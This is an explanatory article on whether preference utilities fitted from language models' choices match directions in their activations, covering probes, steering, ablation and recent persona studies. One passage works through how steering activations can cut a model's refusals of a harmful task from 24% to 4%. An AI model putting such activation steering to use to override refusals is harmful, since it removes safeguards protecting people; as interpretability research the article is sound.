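# Do preference factors measured from a language model's choices match directions in its activations?

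## What are preference factors and activation directions?

A language model's preferences are the regularities in which tasks, activities or outcomes it picks when made to choose. Researchers estimate these preferences by recording many choices and fitting numbers that predict them. They also look for preferences inside the model, as directions in its activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. If the fitted numbers and the directions match, that is some evidence for a stable preference core, a part of the model's preferences that stays the same whatever role or wording a prompt imposes. A full comparison would require estimating a shared factor across many contexts, locating a direction for it, and then measuring the factor again while shifting the model's activations along that direction. As of December 2026, no known study has done all of this, though several experiments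 from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of it.

### From choices to utilities

Suppose a researcher asks a chat model whether it would rather write a short story or summarize a contract. The answer may vary between attempts, so the researcher asks many times and counts how often the model picks each task. Each task is an *option*. The goal is to give each option a *utility*, a number chosen so that differences between utilities predict the model's choices.

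In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed the version of this method that later work on language models builds on. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and showed them in pairs to 23 models. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. For most experiments they ran each prompt ten times, and they repeated every comparison with the two outcomes swapped. They asked about only some of the 124,750 possible pairs. After each round of fitting utilities, an algorithm chose new pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far.

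The simplest formula that links utilities to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces back to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1929. It passes the difference between two utilities through the logistic function:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j))))

Two options with equal utilities each win half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. With these utilities, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

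Three options are few enough to fit by hand. Add a third task, answering a yes-or-no question, and suppose the researcher collects 20 answers for each pair. The story beats the question 14 to 6, the question beats the contract 14 to 6, and the story beats the contract 16 to 4. Only differences matter, so the question can sit at 0. The counts are symmetrical around it, which puts the story at some value s and the contract at −s. The story won 30 of its 40 comparisons, so s has to satisfy

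20 / (1 + exp(−s)) + 20 / (1 + exp(−2s)) = 30

The expected number of wins is 29.4 at s = 0.7, 30.4 at s = 0.8 and 30.0 at s = 0.76. The utilities are therefore about 0.76, 0 and −0.76. They predict 13.6, 13.6 and 16.4 wins out of 20 for the three pairs, and the actual counts were 14, 14 and 16. The predictions are slightly off because the same set of utilities has to fit all three pairs. With hundreds of options, a computer does the search, and Newman gives a fast iterative method that provably reaches the same answer.

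Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model instead, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an option as a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the option with the higher draw wins:

P(i over j) = Φ( (μ(i) − μ(j)) / √(σ²(i) + σ²(j)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The variances allow for a model that is more consistent about some options than others. With the denominator fixed at 1, fitting the Thurstonian formula to the same three tasks gives means of 0.46, 0 and −0.46. These have the same order and even spacing as the earlier values, in a different unit.

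Utilities are fixed only up to shift and scale. Adding 5 to all of them leaves their differences unchanged, and in the Thurstonian model, doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves the predictions unchanged. A utility of zero therefore doesn't mean that an option is neutral, and a utility of 0.76 in one fit can't be compared directly with 0.76 in another. If an option wins every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as its utility goes to infinity. If a chat model turns down a harmful task every time, the likelihood keeps rising as that task's utility goes to negative infinity. Newman solves this problem with a prior, a mild starting assumption that pulls extreme utilities back to finite values.

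Researchers test how well utilities describe a model by using them to predict comparisons left out of the fit. Mazeika and colleagues found that the accuracy of these predictions rose with model size. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, fell below 1%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applies the same method to 28 combinations of model and subject area, all of which pass a threshold of 85% accuracy on held-out pairs. It also tests whether a model does better work when a high-utility outcome depends on success, and its subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap". Utilities that accurately predict a model's answers to A-or-B questions therefore may not determine what it does elsewhere.

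### From many contexts to a factor

So far, all the choices come from one *context*, the set of conditions under which the researcher elicits them. A context can be a language, a wording or a persona prompt, which tells the model to play a character. The *Assistant* is the helpful character that a chat model shows without a persona prompt. Repeating the elicitation in several contexts gives a table with a row for each option and a column for each context. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) built such a table with 500 tasks and 16 columns, 15 for personas and one for the Assistant. They had the model pick which task to complete, whereas Mazeika and colleagues had mostly asked models to state a preference.

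A table of invented numbers continues the example. Each fit has its own zero and unit, so each column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling.

| Option | Assistant | Novelist | Contrarian | Slacker | Option score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short story | 1.22 | 1.37 | −1.08 | −0.71 | 1.25 |
| Answer a yes-or-no question | 0.00 | −0.37 | −0.25 | 1.41 | −0.06 |
| Summarize a contract | −1.22 | −1.00 | 1.33 | −0.71 | −1.19 |
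| *Loading* | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.98 | −0.04 | |

Three of the four columns tell much the same story, one of them upside down. A *factor* is an unobserved variable that accounts for such common variation. With a single factor, the model for the table is

z(i, c) = λ(c) · f(i) + e(i, c)

where z(i, c) is the rescaled utility of option i in context c. The *option score* f(i) is the option's position on the factor, and the *loading* λ(c) gives the strength and sign with which the context reflects it. The remainder e(i, c) is whatever is peculiar to that option in that context. In the table the Assistant and the novelist load strongly on the factor. The contrarian loads just as strongly with the opposite sign. The slacker, who wants only the quickest task, hardly loads on it at all.

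The scores and loadings here come from principal component analysis, which finds the single pattern that explains the most variance in the table, in this case 73%. Factor analysis is a related method that tries to explain only the variance the columns share and treats the rest as noise specific to each column. In the real table of Gilg and colleagues, the first two principal components together explained 52% of the variance. The names people give to factors are interpretations, and neither method determines a factor's sign. When there are several factors, an analyst can also rotate them into one another without changing the fit.

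A stable preference core would appear as a factor with large loadings of the same sign in every context. The contrarian's −0.98 would count against such a core because it reflects the Assistant's ranking in reverse.

### Scores for the respondent

Questionnaires produce a different kind of score, one that describes the respondent. A common instrument is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. It has 57 items, three for each of 19 values (*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, 2025). One hedonism item reads "It is important to him/her to have a good time." In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave this questionnaire and an older 40-item version to language models, which answered on a six-point scale starting at "Not like me at all".

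*AI and My Values* (2026) describes the scoring rule for human participants. A value's score is the mean of its three items minus the respondent's mean over all 57 items. A model that rates the hedonism items 5, 4 and 6 and averages 4.2 overall scores 5 − 4.2 = 0.8 on hedonism. The subtraction corrects for a tendency to give high ratings to everything. The result is a *respondent score*, which places a model, or a model in one context, on a trait or value. In a factor analysis of questionnaire answers, loadings describe the items rather than the respondents, so the item about having a good time should load on hedonism.

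A respondent score, such as 0.8 on hedonism, describes the model relative to its other answers, while an option score, such as 1.25 for the short story, describes the option itself. A rise in the hedonism score after an intervention therefore doesn't show whether the model now ranks any pair of tasks differently.

### Directions in the activations

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each. In Gemma-3-27B, the Google model that Gilg and colleagues mainly study, each vector has 5,376 entries. The network's *layers* run one after another, and each adds its output to the vectors. The running total at each token is the *residual stream*. Because a layer's output for a token depends partly on earlier tokens, the vector at the end of a prompt can hold information about the whole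 prompt.

A vector with 5,376 entries is a point in a space with 5,376 dimensions, and a *direction* is a line along which that point can move. The *readout* of an activation on a direction is its projection onto that line, computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, in two dimensions, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, give a readout of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Researchers look for directions because many concepts appear to be encoded roughly linearly in networks, so that more of a concept means a higher readout.

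One way to find a direction is to train a *probe*, a linear model that predicts some quantity from activations. For preferences, the researcher runs the model on each option, records the activation x(i) at a chosen token and layer, and looks for the weights w and constant b that minimize

Σ (u(i) − w · x(i) − b)² + ρ‖w‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the fitted utilities. The second is the ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small. Gilg and colleagues needed the penalty because they fitted their probe on 4,000 tasks, fewer than its 5,376 weights. Without it, many different sets of weights could reproduce the utilities perfectly and still predict poorly on new tasks. The weights define a direction, which is called a *preference vector* when the utilities come from the model's own choices. Testing the probe on options left out of the fit shows whether it generalizes.

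A difference in means needs no utilities. The researcher collects responses that express some trait or value and responses that do not, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

v = mean of x with the trait − mean of x without it

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes this procedure for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and Han and colleagues use it to obtain a *value vector* for each of Schwartz's ten original values. The result captures every average difference between the two groups, including unintended differences in subject or style. Han and colleagues average over many varied prompts to reduce that risk. A probe has a related weakness, since it will use any feature that correlates with utility in the training tasks.

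Even an accurate preference vector can be interpreted in at least two ways, as the invented table illustrates. According to the *fixed-preference account*, the direction encodes option scores that do not change with the persona, so the readout for the short story would stay high when the model plays the contrarian. According to the *current-evaluation account*, the direction encodes how good an option is for whichever persona is active, so the readout would drop. Data from the Assistant alone fit both accounts equally well.

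### Steering and ablation

A probe can predict choices from information that the model never uses in choosing. To find out whether a direction matters, researchers change the activations along it while the model runs. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream:

x′ = x + α · v

where v has length 1 and the coefficient α sets the strength. With α = 2, the activation (3, 1) from the earlier example becomes (4.2, 2.6), and its readout rises from 2.6 to 4.6. A negative coefficient pushes the other way. The coefficient needs care: *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) reports that it works only within a narrow range. Gilg and colleagues express theirs as a fraction of the average length of the activations at the layer in question, which makes its size easier to judge. They can also steer on the tokens of one task and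 leave the other task alone, so that the push applies to an option and not to the model's state as a whole.

*Ablation* removes the component along the direction:

x′ = x − (v · x) · v

Applied to (3, 1), this gives (1.44, −1.08), whose readout is 0. Steering tests whether increasing or decreasing activity along the direction changes the model's choices, and ablation tests whether removing that activity changes them. The results can differ. For example, if a model carries the same information along several directions, adding to one may change its choices substantially while removing that one makes little difference. Han and colleagues also use the subtraction from ablation to remove from one value vector whatever it shares with another, and then test what is left.

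### Why choices alone are not enough

Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. They concluded that always picking "A" indicated indifference. Averaging over both orders counts such answers as a 50–50 split, and it also improved the prediction of held-out choices across a wide range of models.

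Swapping the order of the options cancels a habit only if the habit depends on position. A model could turn down any task containing certain alarming words and otherwise choose the task with the more familiar format. Its choices would be consistent, free of cycles and easy to fit with utilities, and they might also yield a clear factor across contexts. The choices alone would not distinguish this model from one that represents how good each option is and picks the better one. Gilg and colleagues make the same distinction inside the model, between evaluative representations (an ice cream as good) and descriptive ones (an ice cream as cold).

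Researchers can use activations to tell these cases apart, but a probe alone is not enough. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the Thurstonian mean and variance of each outcome, and in larger models the probes were nearly as accurate as the directly fitted utilities. They took this as evidence of internal utility representations. But a probe could also do well by detecting an outcome's topic, if topic predicts utility well. The evidence would be stronger if the probe's output changed when the model's evaluation of the same option changed, and if altering activity along the direction changed the model's choices. Researchers still need the choices as an independent measure of what the model prefers, against which to check a direction.

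## What would count as a match between a factor and a direction?

A factor and a direction can't be compared by the angle between them, the usual way to compare two vectors, because they belong to different spaces. In the persona experiment of Gilg and colleagues, a factor would consist of 500 option scores, one for each task, and 16 loadings, one for each context. A direction in the same model consists of 5,376 numbers, one for each entry of the residual stream. Computing an angle requires multiplying corresponding entries, and the product of a task's score and an activation coordinate would be meaningless, even if the two lists had the same length. Factors from questionnaires have the same problem, since their loadings describe items.

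Neuroscientists face a similar difficulty when they compare a brain region with a computer model. A direct comparison requires a mapping between neurons and model units, and establishing one generally takes a separate set of data (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013, *Representational geometry*). Language models also need a mapping between them, so Sadeghi and Becker (2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*) used 12,800 neutral texts to fit linear maps between the activations of three models before transferring directions. The correct map for transferring a steering direction from model A to model B is the map from A to B, but for a probe it is the transpose of the map from B to A. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes, and transferred steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own steering directions.

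A researcher also needs a way to relate a factor to a direction. One way is the readout, which turns the direction into a list of numbers, one for each option, that the researcher can correlate with the option scores. Another is steering, which uses the direction to change the model's choices. The researcher can then estimate the scores again from those changes.

A researcher could also train a probe on the option scores and measure the angle between its direction and another direction, but a large angle wouldn't prove a mismatch. Suppose three options have the two-dimensional activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both give readouts of 1, 2 and 3. Real activations also have many correlated coordinates, so the test should be whether two directions order the options alike.

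### Four tests

In the readout test, a researcher checks whether the direction predicts option scores. The researcher collects the model's choices in many contexts, estimates the factor, trains a probe on the scores of some options, and correlates the probe's readout with the scores of the rest. A probe can succeed just by detecting topics, so Gilg and colleagues hold out whole topics for testing. They also compare their probe with one trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that represents a task's content.

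The context test changes the persona and keeps the options the same. The fixed-preference account predicts that the readouts keep their order, and the current-evaluation account predicts that they follow the new persona's utilities. Only differences between the options' readouts count as evidence, because a persona prompt may raise or lower all the readouts together.

For the steering test, the researcher shifts the activations on one option's tokens along the direction, elicits the choices again and refits the scores. To count as a match, the direction must change the steered option's score relative to the others by more than a random direction of the same length would. Some options should stay unsteered as anchors, because without them, rescaling the new fit could hide a real change or create a false one.

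The ablation test removes the direction and checks whether the scores lose their structure. It is informative mainly when they do. Gilg and colleagues found that ablating a direction left nearly all of a model's choices unchanged, even though they could steer its choices along the same direction. This could happen if the model carries the information in several places.

A direction can pass the readout test and do poorly on the steering test for a purely statistical reason. Suppose the average activations of liked and disliked tasks differ by (1, 1), and within each group the first coordinate has nine times the variance of the second. The best linear detector weights each coordinate by its difference divided by its variance, so its weights are proportional to (1/9, 1). It gives the first coordinate little weight because that coordinate is noisy. If the model's choice depends equally on both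 coordinates, steering along the detector changes only one of them much.

Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions that runs from a detector of this kind to the plain difference in means, and tested each one as a probe and as a steering direction for truthfulness and sentiment. They compared steering effects at strengths that caused the same average change in the model's predictions on unrelated text. Detection was best near the detector end, where a random text with the concept scored higher than a random text without it 96–98% of the time, against 60–89% for the difference in means. Steering worked best closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. The best direction for detection differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A researcher who finds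 weak steering along a probe's direction should therefore also try the difference in means before rejecting a match.

### How noise limits the correlation

Even a perfect match would not produce a correlation of 1, because both the option scores and the readouts contain measurement noise. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula for this effect, known as attenuation, and credits it to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

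r(observed) = r(true) × √(R(x) · R(y))

R(x) and R(y) are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning the share of each measure's variance that is not noise. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of yeast proteins, explains the formula. A correlation is a covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Independent errors cancel on average in the covariance, but they add to both variances, so the denominator grows and the correlation shrinks. The study estimates each reliability as the correlation between two repeats of the same measurement.

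If the option scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the readouts 0.9, a perfect match gives an observed correlation of √0.72, or about 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.68 would then mean a true correlation of 0.80. A readout is exactly repeatable for a fixed prompt, but rewording a task without changing its meaning may shift the readout, and that shift counts as noise here. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows how unreliable measures lower the observed correlation, using data from human participants. The study reduced its tasks to several levels of reliability, 1,000 times each, and tended to underestimate the correlation between tasks at the lower levels.

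Gilg and colleagues remeasured the Assistant's utilities for 200 tasks with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", and the results correlated at 0.975 with those from the run without a prompt. This correlation can serve as a rough estimate of the utilities' reliability. If the readouts had no noise, the ceiling would be √0.975, or 0.99, so noise in the utilities would explain very little of any shortfall. A context with fewer comparisons would have a lower ceiling.

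Noise also makes preferences look less stable across personas than they are, because it lowers the correlation between the personas' utilities. If that correlation is 0.60 and each set of utilities has a reliability of 0.8, the correlation corrected for noise is 0.60 / 0.8 = 0.75.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If a probe is trained and tested on scores computed from the same choices, the errors are shared, and the correlation can be too high. Gilg and colleagues avoid this by training on one measurement run and testing on an independent run with different tasks.

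### What the two accounts predict

The factor model from the previous section put everything that the factor didn't explain into one remainder. To derive predictions, it helps to split that remainder in two:

u(i, c) = λ(c) · f(i) + s(i, c) + e(i, c)

Here u(i, c) is the utility, and the loading λ(c) and the option score f(i) are as before. The term s(i, c) is a preference specific to that context, such as the slacker's liking for yes-or-no questions, and e(i, c) is noise. We can separate the two by measuring the same context twice, because only s(i, c) recurs.

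The derivations below are illustrations rather than findings. They assume that the direction encodes exactly one quantity, without error, and that choices depend on utilities through the Bradley-Terry formula.

Under the fixed-preference account, the readout equals f(i) in every context, so changing the persona doesn't change it. The persona must then have its effect later, when the model multiplies the option score by the loading. If steering adds δ to the option score, the utility changes by λ(c) · δ. The effect is large where the loading is large, disappears where the loading is zero and reverses where it is negative.

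Under the current-evaluation account, the readout equals λ(c) · f(i) + s(i, c), so it changes with the persona. Because the readout already includes the multiplication by λ(c), steering raises the utility of the steered option by δ in every context.

The context-specific term allows a more precise context test. A researcher can remove the part of the readouts that the option scores explain, then check whether the remainder still predicts what the persona likes. It should not if the fixed-preference account is correct, but if the current-evaluation account is correct, the remainder should track s(i, c), including the slacker's preference for short questions.

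The accounts also imply different effects of ablation, provided the model doesn't hold the same information elsewhere. Ablating f(i) would leave each persona with only the preferences specific to it, so the slacker would still pick the short question. Ablating the whole evaluation would leave every persona indifferent between all options.

Suppose there are two options, writing an essay with f = 1 and writing a threat with f = −1. The Assistant has a loading of 1 and an evil persona has a loading of −0.5, and neither has peculiar preferences. The Assistant's utilities are then 1 for the essay and −1 for the threat, and the evil persona's are −0.5 and 0.5. Steering adds 2 on the tokens of the threat.

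| Persona | Account | Utility of essay | Utility of threat, before → after | Chance of choosing threat, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Fixed-preference | 1 | −1 → 1 | 0.12 → 0.50 |
| Assistant | Current-evaluation | 1 | −1 → 1 | 0.12 → 0.50 |
| Evil | Fixed-preference | −0.5 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.73 → 0.50 |
| Evil | Current-evaluation | −0.5 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.73 → 0.95 |

The accounts predict the same effect under the Assistant, because they differ only by a multiplication by the loading, which is 1 there. No amount of steering in that context could distinguish them. Under the evil persona, they predict effects of opposite sign. On the fixed-preference account, steering makes the threat look better by the Assistant's standards, and the evil persona dislikes it for that reason.

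The sign of the change in choices matters more than its size, since nobody knows in advance how many units of utility a given steering coefficient corresponds to. The Assistant's choices can provide a calibration. In the example, the coefficient that raises its chance of choosing the threat from 0.12 to 0.50 corresponds to 2 units. But the same coefficient might correspond to more or fewer units under another persona. For a persona with a loading of 0.5, the chance would start at 0.27 and rise to 0.50 on the fixed-preference account or 0.73 on the current-evaluation account, and an error in the calibration could hide that difference. Personas with negative loadings give the clearest test, because the two accounts predict changes in opposite directions. A loading of zero is also useful, since the fixed-preference account predicts no change from 0.50 and the current-evaluation account predicts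 a rise to 0.88.

A direction might also carry a mixture of the two quantities. If a share m of the push acts on the option score and the rest acts on the current evaluation, the utility changes by

(m · λ(c) + 1 − m) · δ

This is zero when the loading is −0.5 and m = 2/3. The evil persona would still choose the threat with probability 0.73, even though the same push strongly affected the Assistant. A null result under one persona could therefore come from two effects that cancel, and detecting them would require testing personas with different loadings.

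When Gilg and colleagues steered an evil persona, its choices moved toward the steered task, as the current-evaluation account predicts. But a direction that only made a task more noticeable could also make every persona choose it more often. The context test helps distinguish these explanations, because there is no obvious reason why a task's noticeability should follow each persona's likes and dislikes.

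### Pushing every option at once

All these predictions depend on steering only one of the two options. Choices depend only on the difference between utilities, so adding the same amount k to both does not change the choice. Adding k to both option scores has no effect either, because it adds λ(c) · k to both utilities. Steering at every token of a prompt is close to adding the same amount to both options, so it is a poor test of option scores. It may still change some choices, because the same steering may not affect every option equally.

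Steering at all tokens can still change behavior a great deal. Suppose the model can write the essay, write the threat or refuse both, with utilities of 1, −1 and 0, and that its chance of taking each course is proportional to exp(u). It refuses 24% of the time. Adding 2 to the utility of both tasks but not to that of refusing cuts refusals to 4%, while the essay remains about 7.4 times as likely as the threat. The model becomes more likely to do each task, although their ranking stays the same. Gilg and colleagues steer at all tokens when they study open-ended behavior such as compliance with harmful requests.

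A respondent score is a more natural target for such steering, because it describes the state of the model as a whole. *Don't Ask* (2026) has models rate their own states numerically while steering them throughout the conversation, including the rating question and the answer. The ratings move significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. No options compete with each other in this design, so the effects of steering don't cancel out. Respondent scores also underlie factors that separate one model from another. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) looks for such factors in the questionnaire answers of many models.

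A direction found from a model's ratings can reflect the rating scale as well as the property being rated. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) asks models to rate how acceptable they find generics, general statements such as "birds fly". It finds a direction for each of six properties of the statements by regressing the activations on the model's ratings of those properties. Five of the property questions use the same scale as the acceptability question. At the point where the model is about to answer, a property's direction therefore partly encodes the number the model will give, and pushing the activations along any such direction raises the rating whatever the property means.

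The Portrait Values Questionnaire is scored by subtracting the respondent's mean rating, which cancels any push that moves every rating by the same amount. Any change that remains has to be specific to hedonism, or at least to some of the values. Forced choices avoid the rating scale, but the options must be presented in both orders to cancel a push toward "A" or "B".

### Comparing whole patterns

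Another method, *representational similarity analysis*, compares two spaces without picking out a direction. It tests whether the same items are close together in both. In Kriegeskorte and Kievit's description, a researcher measures the activity that each item produces, computes the dissimilarity of every pair of items, and correlates the resulting table with a table from another source, such as behavior. Both tables have one entry for each pair of items, so the researcher doesn't need to map neurons to units or tasks to activations.

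The invented table of personas in the previous section gives each task four utilities, one for each context. We can use the differences between two tasks' utilities to calculate a behavioral distance between them. This distance is 4.2 for the short story and the contract, 3.1 for the story and the yes-or-no question, and 3.0 for the question and the contract. The activations would show the same pattern if those for the story and the contract were also the farthest apart. A real analysis would need far more than three pairs.

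Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *From Associations to Activations*, using word meanings instead of preferences. They gave eight models the same 5,000 English nouns and collected more than 17.5 million trials. In a forced-choice task, they gave a model a cue word and 16 candidates, and it picked the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue appeared in 313 trials, enough to pair it once with every other noun. In a free-association task, the model produced five words for each cue, and the researchers repeated this 126 times.

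They then counted how often each cue led to each response, and gave less weight to responses that were common for all cues. Two cues count as similar if they have similar rows of counts. For the internal side, the researchers took each word's activations at every layer, subtracted the average over all words and computed the cosine between each pair. The match at layer ℓ is the correlation between the two sets of similarities:

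r(ℓ) = corr( S_hidden(i, j), S_behavior(i, j) ) over pairs i < j

Averaged over models, layers and ways of extracting the activations, this correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. The researchers attribute the gap to the data each task produces. Forced choice limits answers to a shared list, so any two cues have many responses in common, while free association spreads answers over a large vocabulary. The higher correlation for forced choice is encouraging for preference research, which mostly uses that kind of task.

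The result also depended on the text the activations came from. The forced-choice correlation was 0.35 when Schiekiera and colleagues averaged a word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, and 0.46 when they placed the word in the instructions of the forced-choice task. For preferences, this suggests reading the activations in prompts similar to those that elicit the choices.

The average similarities inside the seven other models correlated at 0.74 with those inside the model under study, well above the correlation for any measure of its own behavior. Much of the match between behavior and activations could therefore come from what all models learn about English nouns. To isolate the rest, the researchers first used the other models and two standard sets of word vectors to predict similarities for words left out of the fit. This baseline explained 57% of the variance on average. Adding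 the model's own forced choices explained about 2 percentage points more, and adding free association explained 0.2 more. The forced choices contained information specific to each model, since a classifier could identify which of the eight models had made them with 99.96% accuracy. A preference study needs the same kind of baseline. If most models tend to choose stories and avoid threats, a match may reflect that shared pattern and reveal little about the particular model.

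Researchers have applied the same idea to personality. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires with 16 subscales, such as empathic concern and loneliness. For each subscale, they computed a direction in a model's activations by subtracting the average for personas with the lowest possible answers from the average for personas with the highest. They compared the cosines between the 16 directions with the correlations between the students' scores. Across 14 variants of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, the match reached 0.66 in the largest instruction-tuned model and never exceeded 0.14 in a base model (one without instruction tuning). *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that the relations between trait directions also match a human pattern recovered from millions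 of impressions of personality.

Matching human data is different from matching the model's own behavior, and the results of Hsu and colleagues show that one can occur without the other. Given a student's answers to one questionnaire, the base version of the largest model predicted the student's answers to the others. Its predictions reproduced the human correlations but made them about 28% stronger. Yet the model's directions barely matched the human pattern, at 0.13. Probes on its activations could still predict the students' answers. The probes' predictions exaggerated the human correlations even more, but tests on synthetic data showed that the probing method itself can inflate correlations by up to about half when the signal is weak.

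Hsu and colleagues also steered one model along each of 16 directions fitted by regression. They recorded the change in its answers on every subscale and removed the shifts common to a whole row or column of the resulting table. The remaining pattern correlated with the human one at 0.28. A similar run with directions from the subtraction method gave a correlation of 0.14, which was not statistically significant. They treat all of this as exploratory and distinguish between the claims that a probe can decode the information, that the directions have a human-like arrangement, and that steering changes the answers.

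For preferences, whole-pattern comparison has two further limits. First, it combines all the differences between activations, including those in topic, length and style, so a single preference direction among 5,376 dimensions might predict choices very well but hardly affect the overall similarities. Second, it cannot detect a reversal. If the contrarian's utilities all change sign, every distance between tasks stays the same, because −a and −b are as far apart as a and b. A persona that reversed the Assistant's preferences would therefore count as a perfect match, and detecting the reversal requires the signed readouts and the steering effects.

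## Can a direction in the activations predict what a model chooses?

The probing study by Gilg and colleagues is the closest existing experiment to the readout test. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on utilities from a single context, the Assistant, whereas a full test would use option scores estimated across many contexts.

### From 6,000 tasks to one direction

The 6,000 tasks came from five sources. WildChat contains real requests to ChatGPT, Alpaca contains short instructions, MATH contains competition problems, BailBench contains harmful requests that tend to make models refuse, and STRESS-TEST contains prompts that set values against each other. The researchers showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks in random order, and each model had to pick one task from each pair and complete it. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on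 the same project, gives the wording of the instructions, which require the reply to begin with "Task A:" or "Task B:", followed by the model's attempt at that task. In the earlier version, each of 10,000 tasks appeared in about 15 comparisons.

Gilg and colleagues showed the model one task at a time, as an ordinary request with no mention of a choice. They recorded the residual stream activations at the end of the user's turn, just before the reply would begin. On Gemma they used the marker that closes the turn, and on Qwen they used the last token of the prompt. Because the prompt contains only one task, the activations can't reflect a comparison with another option or a plan to answer "A". They fitted the ridge probe on 4,000 tasks, chose the penalty with another 1,000 and kept 1,000 for testing. Varying the penalty over a twentyfold range hardly affected the correlation on the validation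 tasks, which stayed between 0.862 and 0.870.

On separate tasks, the readouts correlated with the utilities at 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen, so one direction accounts for about 75% of the variance in Gemma's utilities and 89% in Qwen's. Noise in the utilities explains part of the rest. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, utilities from three fresh runs correlated with the original ones at 0.94, so even a perfect readout would reach a correlation of only √0.94, or 0.97. The probe in that version reached 0.86, or about 0.89 after correcting for this noise. It also identified the chosen task in 77% of pairs, compared with about 87% for the fitted utilities themselves.

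In the same report, a probe on a third model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.915 overall but did poorly on topics close to safety. The model refused about 35% of harmful requests, which probably distorted the utilities the probe was trained to predict for those requests. The probe even predicted utilities on the safety-related topics better when it was trained without them.

### Does the probe only read what a task is about?

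Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe only detects topics. They sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and predicted the utilities of the tasks in the one left out. They repeated this for every topic and pooled the predictions. The correlation fell slightly on Gemma, to 0.834, and somewhat more on Qwen, to 0.872. Pooling makes the test harder because the probe has to get an unfamiliar topic's average utility roughly right as well as order the tasks within it.

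New topics can still resemble old ones, so a probe on the model should be compared with a probe that has only a good description of the text. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the baseline was a probe on a small text encoder, which reached 0.35 on topics left out of training, against 0.82 for the probe on Gemma. A commenter objected that an encoder with 22 million parameters was too weak for a fair comparison. The author then tried a much larger encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which came close to the 0.63 reached by a probe on the base version of Gemma. Much of the original gap therefore came from the weak baseline.

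The base model's 0.63 is also hard to interpret. A base model has not been trained to act as the Assistant, yet its activations predict the Assistant's preferences fairly well. The report offers two explanations. Pretraining may teach a model to represent the values of the character it is simulating, or the base model may have rich descriptive features that happen to correlate with value.

The later study used the larger encoder throughout. Both models' probes beat it, and the gap widened on topics left out of training. Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the probes separate 500 true statements from 500 false ones. The mean readouts differed by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the readouts follow bell curves of equal width, a random true statement outscores a random false one about 91% and 82% of the time, respectively. But the encoder was competitive with the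 probes on this test and on separating political opinions by party. It also separated harmful from benign requests better than the preference vector did when the readouts came from the end of the user's turn.

These results mean that a direction's ability to separate good from bad or true from false is weak evidence that it is evaluative, since text features can support the same separation. They don't prove that the preference vector is descriptive, because the encoder's probe was trained on the same utilities and may have learned to pick up some evaluation too.

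The researchers changed the model's preferences without changing the tasks by adding prompts such as "You adore cheese." and "You hate cheese." For each task, they measured how much the prompt changed the readout and how often the model chose the task. The earlier report lists eight subjects, from cats to rainy weather, with six new tasks for each. On tasks about the subject of the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. Much of this correlation comes from the two changes having the same sign, because liking prompts push both measures one way and hating prompts push both the other way. Across all tasks, including those unrelated to the prompt, the earlier report found a correlation of 0.65.

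That report also refitted the utilities under these prompts. The new utilities correlated at only 0.11 with the Assistant's, so a readout that still followed the Assistant's preferences would have correlated with the new ones at about 0.11. The actual readouts reached 0.63. This result matches the current-evaluation account's prediction, at least for preferences that a prompt states outright.

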